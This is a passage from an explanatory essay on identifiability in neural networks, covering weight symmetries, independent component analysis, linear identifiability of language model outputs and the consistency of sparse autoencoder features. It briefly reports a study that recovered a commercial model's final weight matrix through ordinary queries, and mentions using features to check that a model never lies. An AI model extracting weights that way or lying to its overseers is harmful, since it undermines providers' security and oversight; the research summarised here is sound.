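Farrugia-Roberts lists the conditions in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023). No *aᵢ* or *bᵢ* may be zero, and no two units may have the same pair (*bᵢ*, *cᵢ*) or pairs that differ only in sign. Two networks that meet these conditions compute the same function only if reordering units and flipping signs turns one into the other. If two units share the same *b* and *c*, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output, as with *a* and *b* in the sealed machine. Such cases are extremely rare when weights are chosen at random, but Farrugia-Roberts warns that training does not choose at random and may favour them because they are simple.

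Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, announced an extension to any number of layers in 1993, and Charles Fefferman published the full proof in 1994. In their theorem the outputs also determine how many layers there are and how wide each one is. The conditions are stricter:

- every weight is non-zero
- the biases, the constants that units add to their inputs, are non-zero and differ in absolute value within a layer
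- the ratio between the weights from one unit to two units in the next layer is not a fraction *p*/*q* with *q* up to 100 times that layer's width.

The proof treats the input as a complex number. The output of a first-layer tanh unit becomes infinite at certain evenly spaced complex inputs, and the position and spacing of these points determine the unit's bias and weight, up to sign. The corresponding points for each later layer accumulate around those of the layer before, so the pattern determines the number of layers.

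ReLU networks are more likely to have extra symmetries. If two units in the second hidden layer have only positive incoming weights and biases, they never switch off, because their inputs come from ReLUs and are never negative. Their own ReLUs then have no effect, so we can mix the two units slightly, as in the first example. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that networks with extra symmetries fill a region of positive volume in the space of possible weights, so randomly chosen weights can land in it.

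Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that, if the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, there is a whole region of weights that the network's behaviour determines up to reordering and rescaling its neurons. They also show that a network can have redundancies beyond these two even when no smaller network computes the same function.

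All of this assumes that we know the output for every input. Xia and Xu (2025) proved in *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* that no finite set of samples can definitively identify a ReLU network with one hidden layer, even if it has no redundant units.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) spent under $20 on ordinary queries to recover the final weight matrix of two commercial OpenAI language models, ada and babbage, up to an unknown linear transformation. They also proved that no one can recover such a matrix exactly from a transformer's outputs. A better method could in principle narrow the unknown transformation to a rotation, but no further under their assumptions. We would expect this limit because the residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's behaviour.

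### Defining interpretability by symmetry

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining interpretability through symmetries that relate a model to a person, not one set of weights to another. The basic symmetry requires that running the model and translating its output into the person's terms gives the same answer as translating the input first and letting the person predict the result.

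Nobody could check this for every possible input, so the second condition requires a compressed version of the input that keeps everything relevant to the output. The third requires that translation preserve concepts, so that a word and its translation apply to the same objects, as "black" and "noir" do. The last requires that the model belong to a class the person can reason about. For example, a model that computes XOR is interpretable to a researcher who can use piecewise-linear functions, but not to a student who thinks only in linear terms and so cannot simulate it.

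Barbiero and colleagues see this dependence on the user as a strength, because it makes the definition testable without claiming that one explanation suits everyone. But their proposal would choose between the two versions of our two-unit network by checking which version's variables match the user's concepts, and a good match would not show that anything in the network itself singles out those variables.

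### Facts about the network and facts about the notation

A statement about a network's internals describes the network, and not just one way of writing it down, only if it stays true under every symmetry. This is the condition that Joshi and colleagues place on identifiable quantities, applied to weights. Some typical claims pass and others fail:

| Claim | Passes? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 512 in this feed-forward layer responds to French | Yes, apart from the number | Reordering changes only the neuron's label |
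| This ReLU neuron is active on this input | Yes | Rescaling is always positive |
| This ReLU neuron's activation is 3.2 | No | Rescaling can make it any positive number |
| Entry 300 of the residual stream tracks sentiment | No | Rotation can spread it over many entries |
| Two residual-stream directions are at right angles | Yes | Rotation preserves angles |
| Two keys in this head point in similar directions | No | Query-key changes can alter the angle |
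| This head attends strongly to the previous word | Yes | It depends only on the query-key product |

In models with LayerNorm, the claim about right angles applies to angles measured after leaving out the direction in which all entries are equal. Normalisation removes anything along that direction before a later component can read it.

Gradients, which measure how sensitive a model's error is to each weight, can mislead in the same way. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that scaling up a head's query weights and scaling down its key weights to match can change how heads rank by gradient size. A researcher who uses such a ranking to decide which heads matter is therefore partly measuring an arbitrary choice of scale.

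In the sealed machine, disconnecting *b* revealed the value of *a*. We cannot use an intervention in this way to choose between a residual stream and its rotated version. Adding a vector *s* to the original stream has the same effect as adding *sQ* to the rotated one, so every steering experiment on one has an exact counterpart on the other. But setting entry 300 to zero in both versions removes a different direction from each and will usually have different effects. Switching off single entries therefore shows what those directions do, but gives no reason to divide the stream along them.

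## What do identifiability theorems prove about representations?

The theorems about weights don't establish how much the vectors inside a network can vary. Other theorems address this question, and they cover two problems. The first is recovering the hidden variables assumed to have produced some data, which is impossible without extra assumptions. The second is determining how much the internal vectors of two networks can differ when the networks give the same outputs. In the final layer of a language model, these vectors can differ only by a linear map.

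### Hidden causes can be remixed

Suppose two people talk at once, and two microphones each record a mixture of their voices. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover the voices from the recordings alone. It searches for a way to unmix the recordings into statistically independent signals, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other.

This fails if the sources are Gaussian, meaning that their values follow a bell curve. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be independent Gaussian sources with mean 0 and variance 1, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

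*u* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 and *v* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/√2.

Both *u* and *v* have variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so *u* and *v* are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. No amount of data can show which pair is the original. The same is true of a rotation by any other angle.

Most other distributions don't have this problem. Suppose two sources are independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. Their sum and difference have zero covariance, but whenever the sum is 2 or −2, the difference is 0. This rotated pair is therefore dependent, and an analyst looking for independent sources would reject it. If the mixing is linear, ICA can recover non-Gaussian sources up to order and scale.

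When the mixing can be nonlinear, independence is again not enough to identify the sources. For example, suppose two independent sources are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. We can convert each to a Gaussian by matching percentiles, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes 1, then rotate the pair by 45 degrees as above and convert each result back to a number between 0 and 1. The two new variables are also independent and uniform, but each depends on both original sources. The point (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is, but (0.5, 0.84) becomes (0.76, 0.24), so changing only the second source changes both new variables.

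Every step is reversible, so if some function generates the data from the original sources, another generates exactly the same data from the remixed ones. This remixing works for any independent sources with continuous distributions. Joshi and colleagues credit Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen (1999) and Francesco Locatello and colleagues (2019) with the general result that nobody can recover hidden variables from such data without further assumptions. Requiring an autoencoder's internal coordinates to be independent would therefore not make them unique.

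### What restores uniqueness

Ruling out the remixed sources takes either more varied data or stronger assumptions about how the sources produce the data.

One way to get more varied data is to use an auxiliary variable, something observable that changes how the sources are distributed, such as the time of a recording. Suppose both Gaussian sources have variance 1 in the morning, but *s*₁ has variance 4 in the afternoon. In the afternoon, the covariance of *u* and *v* is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent and the analyst can reject them as the sources. A false set of sources is much less likely to look independent under many conditions than under one. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) describes a theorem of this kind that Hyvärinen and two co-authors published in 2018. It shows that the sources of a nonlinear mixture can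 be recovered up to an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant shift.

Interventions are a more direct way to distinguish the sources from remixed versions of them. If an experimenter changes only one source, several of the remixed variables will usually change. Causal representation learning, which tries to recover hidden causal variables from data, typically relies on data from several such interventions.

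Researchers who can't intervene may still be able to find pairs of observations that differ in only a few sources. If *s*₁ alone changes by 3 units, the change is (3, 0) in the original coordinates and about (2.1, 2.1) after a 45-degree rotation. Looking for coordinates in which the changes are sparse therefore favours the originals. Joshi and colleagues apply this idea to language model activations, using pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. Given enough variety in the pairs, their method provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together, it cannot separate them. SAEs rely on a different assumption, that each activation is sparse, which requires separate theorems.

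Finally, one can limit how the sources produce the data. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) considers functions that nearly preserve distances, so that a small change in the sources always produces a change of similar size in the data. Sliding a white square across a black image is an example, because each small step changes the same number of pixels. If two such functions generate the same data, their sources can differ only by something close to a rotation. ICA can then remove the rotation if the sources are independent and non-Gaussian.

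Nelson and colleagues tested this by training ordinary autoencoders on four sets of images with known factors, such as the position of an object, and applying ICA to the internal coordinates. They scored how close each coordinate came to encoding only one factor. The average score was 0.65 with ICA and 0.39 without it, and the best of three specialised methods scored 0.59. These are best-case figures, because the researchers used the known factors to choose each method's settings.

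These results all concern what Nelson and colleagues call structural identifiability, which means recovering the variables that produced the data. They contrast it with statistical identifiability, which requires only that every successful training run ends with the same representation, up to a simple transformation. Nobody knows whether independent hidden variables produce ordinary text, so statistical identifiability is easier to apply to language models. But it establishes only that training reproduces the same representation, which could still describe the world poorly.

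### Two language models with the same outputs

A language model converts a text *x* into a final vector *f*(*x*) and compares it with a vector *g*(*y*) for each possible next token *y*, a token being a word or part of a word. The probability of *y* is

*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a second model has vectors *f*′ and *g*′ of the same dimension *d*, and gives every token the same probability as the first model after every text. Roeder and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, *f*′(*x*) = *Af*(*x*) for some invertible matrix *A*. The proof has four steps:

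1. Choose a reference token *y*₀ and divide the probability of *y* by the probability of *y*₀. This cancels *Z*(*x*). Taking the logarithm leaves the log-odds, *f*(*x*)·(*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀)).
2. The two models have the same probabilities, so they have the same log-odds: *f*′(*x*)·(*g*′(*y*) − *g*′(*y*₀)) = *f*(*x*)·(*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀)).
3. Pick *d* tokens and write this equation for each of them. If *L* is the matrix whose columns are the differences *g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀), and *L*′ is the same for the second model, the equations become *L*′ᵀ*f*′(*x*) = *L*ᵀ*f*(*x*).
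4. If the columns of each matrix are linearly independent, both matrices are invertible, so *f*′(*x*) = (*L*′ᵀ)⁻¹*L*ᵀ*f*(*x*). This is *Af*(*x*) with *A* = (*L*′ᵀ)⁻¹*L*ᵀ.

Only token vectors appear in *A*, so the same matrix works for every text.

For example, take two-dimensional vectors and the tokens "yes", "no" and "maybe", with "maybe" as the reference. In the first model, the differences for "yes" and "no" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and some text has the vector (2, 1). The log-odds are then 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no". In the second model, the differences are (1, −1) and (0, 1), and the same text has the vector (3, 1). The log-odds are 3 − 1 = 2 and 1 again. The matrix that turns each text's vector in the first model into its vector in the second is

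*A* = [[1, 1], [0, 1]],

which adds the second coordinate to the first.

The requirement in step 4, called the diversity condition, needs at least *d* + 1 tokens. GPT-2, a language model with about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 dimensions, has enough. An image classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional final layer cannot meet the condition because it has too few classes.

For the final layer, the output formula justifies using only linear functions to match representations. The vector *f*(*x*) affects the output only through dot products, and under the diversity condition, representations that give equal dot products must be linearly related. The theorem does not assume that text has hidden causes or that any direction has a meaning.

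The theorem allows *A* to be any invertible matrix because *f* and *g* can be arbitrary functions. But in many transformers, the final normalisation step allows rotations and rules out most other matrices.

Roeder and colleagues looked for the predicted pattern in four sizes of GPT-2, using about 2,000 sentences. After the best linear alignment, the models' final-layer vectors were much more strongly correlated than their vectors at three earlier layers. But the theorem doesn't strictly apply to these models, because their dimensions and outputs differ. Nelson and colleagues compared two more similar models, copies of Pythia-160M that differed only in the random choices made during training. The best linear map from one copy to the other left an average error of 13% of the diameter of the set of vectors, compared with 15% for the best rotation and 22% for only reordering the coordinates.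 Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment excellent, but a 13% error is far from the exact match that the theorem gives for identical outputs.

### Parts of the vector that do not affect the output

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, work out what happens without the diversity condition. In one example, a model has three tokens with the vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Subtracting the first from the other two gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the log-odds depend only on the second coordinate of *f*(*x*), and the first can be anything. They add a cosine wave to the first coordinate, which bends straight lines of text vectors into curves without changing any probability.

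The general theorem separates the part of each vector that affects the dot products from the part that does not. Two models have the same output distribution if and only if invertible linear maps take one model's relevant parts to the other's while preserving the dot products. The remaining parts can differ arbitrarily.

The theorem also covers models of different sizes. It implies that models with the same distribution use the same number of dimensions to produce it. If the smallest GPT-2, with 768 dimensions, had exactly the same outputs as the largest, with 1,600, at least 832 dimensions of the larger model's final layer would have no effect on its predictions.

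### Linear properties hold in all equivalent models or in none

Interpretability researchers often find that a language model represents something linearly. For example, a linear probe can tell English text from French. Marconato and colleagues asked whether finding such a linear property in one model shows that every model with the same outputs has it.

They define linearity in terms of questions. Let *s* be a text and *sq* the same text followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" The model represents this question linearly if there is a fixed matrix *Q* and a fixed vector *c* such that *f*(*sq*) = *Qf*(*s*) + *c* for every text *s*. A linear probe applied to *f*(*s*) can then predict how the model would divide its probability between "yes" and "no" if the question were added to the text.

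Now take a second model with *f*′ = *Af*. Then

*f*′(*sq*) = *Af*(*sq*) = *A*(*Qf*(*s*) + *c*) = (*AQA*⁻¹)*f*′(*s*) + *Ac*.

The second model therefore also represents the question linearly, with the matrix *AQA*⁻¹ and the vector *Ac*. The argument also works in reverse, so either all models with these outputs have the property or none does. Without the diversity condition, this holds only for properties that depend on the parts of the vectors that affect the output.

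A similar result explains the well-known pattern that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Considering only the parts that affect the output, the two differences are parallel exactly when the log-odds of "easy" against "easiest" are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of "lucky" against "luckiest" after every text. These log-odds are part of the model's behaviour, so every model with the same behaviour shares the pattern.

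The theorem does not explain why language models have linear properties. It would also apply to four strings of random characters if their probabilities followed the same pattern.

The theorem also doesn't explain why researchers often see parallel lines when they plot a model's vectors along the directions in which they vary most. If the parts of these vectors with no effect on the output were large and irregular, they would dominate such plots and hide the parallels. Marconato and colleagues suggest that either the models meet the diversity condition, or training tends to produce tidy solutions for reasons unrelated to the output distribution. In the second case, representations would be more uniform in practice than the theorem requires.

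### Models with nearly the same outputs

Two language models trained separately never have exactly the same output distribution. Neither model can match the training data perfectly, because the output formula gives every possible text a probability above zero, and some texts never occur.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have almost the same output distributions and still have final vectors that no linear map can match up. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and showed that such pairs of models exist however small the divergence is required to be.

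One construction begins with a model in which each text's vector points roughly towards the vector of the token it predicts. A second model rearranges the token vectors and moves each cluster of text vectors with its token, so every text still predicts the same token but the tokens have different neighbours. Lengthening all the token vectors makes both models more certain of their predictions, which brings their outputs closer together without changing the text vectors. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 cut the divergence between the models' outputs from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average correlation between the two sets of text vectors, after the best linear alignment, never rose above 0.001.

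This can happen because the KL divergence weights each token by its probability. When a model is almost certain that the next word is "cat", the relative chances of "spaceship" and "chair" barely affect the divergence. But the proof that *f*′ = *Af* requires the log-odds of *d* different tokens to match, and those of unlikely tokens matter as much as any others.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in image classifiers they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one model, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another they lay between the automobiles and the horses. The two models predicted almost equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation between their vectors was only 0.55. This shows that equally good models can have different representations, but not that models with nearly the same outputs can,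 because the divergence between these two was about 1.1, higher than anywhere in the simulation. The vectors also had only two dimensions, so there was little room to arrange the classes except around a circle, where their order is easy to change.

The same paper proposes a stricter measure of closeness, which compares the log-probabilities of tokens without weighting them by how likely the tokens are. If two models are within ε of each other on this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2*d*ε, on a scale where 1 means entirely dissimilar. This guarantee is hard to use because it is informative only if ε is below 1/(2*d*). That threshold is 0.25 for the two-dimensional classifiers, whose actual distance was about 1.55, and 0.00065 for a 768-dimensional model.

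In practice, separately trained models may be more alike than these theorems guarantee. When Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data, wider networks were closer on the stricter measure and had more similar representations. Roeder and colleagues also found that linear similarity increased with network size and the amount of data.

### Earlier layers

Most interpretability research studies the middle layers of a model, where the proof does not apply. The proof requires *f*(*x*) to reach the output through a single dot product, but a middle-layer activation passes through many nonlinear steps first. Nielsen and colleagues described the identifiability of these layers as an open problem.

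Nelson and colleagues have since proved an approximate result. Suppose that two trained networks compute the same outputs, and that in both of them the layers after a certain point stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + *L*. The activations at that point are then the same in both networks up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

*c*√(2*L* + *L*²)Δ,

where *c* and Δ are constants that do not depend on the network. If *L* is zero, the later layers preserve distances exactly. The activations must then have the same spacing in both networks, and only rotations, reflections and shifts keep all the spacing the same.

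The square root makes the permitted error grow quickly. It is 0.14 when *L* is 1% and 0.46 when *L* is 10%. A language model could easily have a much larger *L*, because its later layers may discard differences between texts that do not matter for the next word, which shrinks some distances almost to nothing. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that *L* is hard to measure in practice, although some common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances. In small autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits, where they could control *L*, separately trained copies matched better when *L* was lower.

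Rotations of the residual stream leave a transformer's behaviour unchanged, so a theorem based on outputs alone could not determine the rotation. Nelson and colleagues propose determining it by applying independent component analysis (ICA) to the activations. If the activations have independent, non-Gaussian components, ICA identifies a set of axes up to order and sign. They tested how well these axes matched between separately trained copies of a model. Fitting the best rotation directly matched the copies better than simple reordering did, and ICA achieved 25% of that improvement in Pythia-160M and nearly 60% in one image model. Even a perfect score would show only that the same axes appear in every copy, and calling them concepts would require further evidence.

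### What survives each kind of ambiguity

These theorems leave different amounts of ambiguity. The strongest determine a representation up to the order and scale of its coordinates. Blockwise results allow mixing within blocks of coordinates but not between them. Affine results allow any invertible linear map plus a shift. The weakest allow any invertible map, as in the autoencoder example. The table shows which statements about a representation remain true under each kind of ambiguity, assuming any mixing within blocks is linear.

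| Statement | Order and scale | Blockwise | Affine | Any invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate carries sentiment and nothing else | Yes | No | No | No |
| One block of coordinates carries sentiment, and no other block does | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A flat boundary separates English from French | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two differences between vectors are parallel | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
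| Some decoder can recover the sentiment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two directions are at right angles | No | No | No | No |

The matrix *A* = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] from the "yes" and "no" example can change the angle between two directions while keeping two groups of points separable by a flat boundary. Suppose English texts have a positive first coordinate and French texts a negative one, as with (1, 3) and (−1, 3). The matrix moves these points to (4, 3) and (2, 3). Both first coordinates are now positive, so their sign no longer separates the languages. But subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives 1 for the English text and −1 for the French text, so a tilted flat boundary still separates them. The matrix also moves the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which reduces the angle between them from 90 to 45 degrees.

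Rescaling the coordinates can also change angles. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but doubling the first coordinate turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are about 53 degrees apart. Rotations preserve every angle but can mix all the coordinates, so they do not fit neatly into this ranking.

A transformer's own symmetries preserve right angles between residual-stream directions, but the next-token theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it compares only output distributions and assumes nothing about how each network computes its vectors. A claim that two concepts are at right angles therefore has to rely on the architecture as well as the outputs.

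Even an affine guarantee is enough for many purposes, such as training a linear probe, though different safety tasks need guarantees of different strengths. But it cannot show that a particular coordinate is the model's concept of sentiment, because an equally good description could mix sentiment with something else. To rule that out, researchers have to assume, for example, that concepts vary independently or that only a few change at a time, and they cannot check such an assumption from the output distribution.

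## Do sparse autoencoders find the model's own features?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) depend on the assumption that only a few features are active in any one activation. If this is true, sparsity might single out one description among the many that fit, as statistical independence does when separating mixed voices. This requires that sparse descriptions be unique, that training find them, and that the model's activations be sums of a few features.

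### The strong feature hypothesis

Most research on SAEs starts from the idea that an activation is a weighted sum of directions,

*h* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *zₘdₘ*,

where the directions are the same for every input and most of the weights are zero. On a weak version of this idea, networks represent many features as directions, and there is plenty of evidence for that. The strong feature hypothesis adds that the list of directions is complete and that each one stands for a single simple concept. A long enough catalogue would then describe everything the model computes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that some researchers' hopes of listing every feature, and so of checking that a model will never lie, seem to presuppose one correct decomposition.

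Some people who work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) doubt the strong claim that SAEs find the model's own features, partly because nobody has defined what makes a concept simple. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of breeds, and a larger dictionary always allows finer divisions. At the extreme, a dictionary with one vector for each training example would describe every activation perfectly without explaining any of them.

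Some of a network's variables may also have no meaning outside its computation. For example, a loop counter in an ordinary program records how many times a step has run. It does not correspond to any property of the input, so we could not learn its meaning from the inputs that make it large.

Finally, a system's behavior can reflect knowledge that it has no variable for. A chess program that searches many moves ahead may choose a move because of the result of the whole search, without needing to represent the reason. Similarly, a model might reliably pursue a goal without having a direction for it.

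These arguments show only that the strong hypothesis could be false of language models. Training an SAE isn't enough to determine whether it is false, because an SAE produces a list of directions even if the activations weren't built from one.

### What an SAE optimises

A standard SAE computes its weights as *z* = ReLU(*Wh* + *c*) and its reconstruction as *ĥ* = *Dz* + *b*. Training adjusts *W*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimise the average of

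‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *zₘ*).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty on the weights relative to that error. The columns of *D* must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the dictionary vectors longer and the weights smaller. A newer design, the TopK SAE, has no penalty and keeps only the *k* largest weights. Researchers call each entry of *z*, together with its dictionary vector, a latent.

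This objective favours short, accurate descriptions of an activation, but it has no term for what the model does with the activation afterwards. We therefore need a further argument to show that the best short description is the one the model uses.

### When sparse descriptions are unique

Take a dictionary of three vectors, or atoms, in a plane:

*a*₁ = (1, 0), *a*₂ = (0, 1) and *a*₃ = (1, 1)/√2.

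Suppose the atoms are *a*₁ = (1, 0), *a*₂ = (0, 1) and *a*₃ = (1, 1)/√2. If every activation uses only one atom, it lies on one of three lines, and we can see which. The activation (3, 3), for example, can only be 3√2 times *a*₃. But if activations can use two atoms, (2, 1) could be 2*a*₁ + *a*₂ or *a*₁ + √2*a*₃. The standard penalty is lower for the second description, because its weights add up to about 2.4 instead of 3, but the network may have built the activation from *a*₁ and *a*₂.

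*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) uses the spark condition, which requires that two different codes, each with at most *k* non-zero weights, never produce the same activation. This is true exactly when every set of 2*k* or fewer atoms is linearly independent. The three atoms above meet the condition for *k* = 1, because no two lie on the same line, but not for *k* = 2, because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent.

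The spark condition makes codes unique when the dictionary is known, but an SAE has to learn the dictionary too. Suppose two atoms always appear together, in varying proportions. Their activations then fill a plane, and any other pair of directions in that plane would describe them just as sparsely. If the first atom sometimes appears with a third atom instead of the second, those activations fill another plane, and the two planes meet in a line along the first atom's direction.

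Hillar and Sommer's proof uses intersections like this one to identify every atom. Their theorem says that any rival dictionary is the same as the original, apart from the order and scale of its atoms, under these conditions:

- the original dictionary meets the spark condition, and every sample uses at most *k* of its atoms
- the samples include enough examples of every possible combination of *k* atoms
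- the rival has the same number of atoms and reconstructs every sample exactly, using at most *k* of them.

If the weights are random, *k* + 1 samples of each combination of *k* atoms are enough. Choosing 3 of 16 atoms gives 560 combinations, so 2,240 samples are enough. For 64 of 16,384 atoms, the condition calls for about 10¹⁸² samples. No collection of text could meet it, and many combinations of concepts never occur. Hillar and Sommer note, however, that in experiments the method often works with less data than their theorems require.

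Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that TopK SAEs come closest to meeting this theorem's conditions, because they fix the number of active latents and are trained only to reduce reconstruction error. In a small artificial test with 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, the average cosine similarity between true and learned atoms was 0.97 for TopK SAEs and 0.63 for standard ones. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) But on real activations, SAEs always leave some error, so the theorem does not guarantee that two of them will agree.

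### Training the same SAE twice

To test whether SAEs learn the same features in practice, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on a feed-forward block of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed that set the starting weights.

Paulo and Belrose then paired off the latents to maximize average similarity, once using the dictionary vectors and once using the encoder vectors, which determine when each latent is active. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees). Only 42% of the latents were shared. The figure was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model.

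Training more SAEs helped only a little. With nine, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had clear meanings, so a single SAE probably misses many features that people would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations rather than a list of the features the model actually uses.

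Song and colleagues, who also used Pythia-160M, are more optimistic. They found an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched latents in their TopK SAEs. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because an average of 0.80 can include many poor matches, and Song and colleagues used half as many latents and chose the training settings that gave the most agreement. The average was 0.96 for the most frequently active latents but only 0.51 for the rarest, which is a drawback for anyone looking for an important feature that rarely appears.

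### Larger dictionaries

Even if every run gave the same features, those features could depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that the features do not break down into simpler ones. They tested completeness and atomicity on SAEs of eight sizes, from 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small.

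One test of completeness, called stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller SAE was missing something. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so the new latent should replace an old one. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Smaller SAEs are therefore incomplete, and nothing in these experiments suggests a size at which new latents stop appearing.

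To test whether an SAE's latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the dictionary vectors of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE represented each vector as a sum of about four vectors from a list of 2,304. For example, it broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

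The meta-SAE result shows that many latents can be broken down, but it doesn't show that the parts are more basic. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary vectors, and its own latents might break down further. The model could also use a single variable for Einstein whose direction happens to be close to a sum of other directions.

Leask and colleagues explain how a sparsity penalty can produce such combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, and every input has one of each. A dictionary with a vector for each colour and each shape has six vectors and needs two active latents for a blue square, while a dictionary with a vector for each coloured shape has nine and needs only one. Both reconstruct every input exactly, but the larger dictionary incurs a lower penalty because it uses fewer active latents. The uniqueness theorem doesn't rule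 this out, because it applies only to dictionaries of the same size.

Even the dictionary of six is not unique if colours and shapes always have the same strength. We can add any vector *v* to all three colours and subtract it from all three shapes without changing any coloured shape, as with *a* and *b* in the sealed machine. Inputs with a colour but no shape would remove this ambiguity, but these data contain none.

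### Unstable features in stable subspaces

When a latent fails to reappear in a second run, the new SAE may have missed that part of the activation space or divided it up differently. To investigate this, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a dictionary vector with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to its own, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

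Removing the unstable latents damaged the model's next-word predictions much less than removing stable ones did, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for how rarely they were active. The unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared across runs, but the subspaces they spanned closely matched. This suggests that different runs often produce different axes for the same subspace. However, by one measure, the unstable latents occupied about 60% of the available dimensions and the stable ones about 80%, so this is a much weaker finding than recovering a particular plane would be.

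To check that this explanation could work, Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features. They gave 80 of the features unrelated directions and put the other 20 in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, though the runs partly agreed on where the plane was. The spark condition explains why, since any three of the 20 are linearly dependent, like the three atoms in the earlier example.

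We would expect this if interpretability could recover structure only up to equivalence. But failing to recover a set of axes doesn't show that there is no true one, because the artificial data contained 20 particular directions that the SAEs could not find. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that some unstable latents in real models may have other causes.

The unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens of training. Standard SAEs with a sparsity penalty were much more stable, with less than 1% unstable and about 80% stable, but they reproduced 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose also found standard SAEs more consistent than TopK ones, but Song and colleagues found the opposite, so the ranking seems to depend on the training settings and the measure of agreement.

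### Comparison with random baselines

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations and how easily people or language models can interpret its latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good scores on these measures show that an SAE has found the right features.

The first experiment used artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real text. Four types of SAE, all with the correct number of latents and sparsity, reproduced about 71% of the variance. But the TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Random directions like these normally meet the spark condition with 20 active, so the problem was probably the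 training rather than ambiguity about the dictionary.

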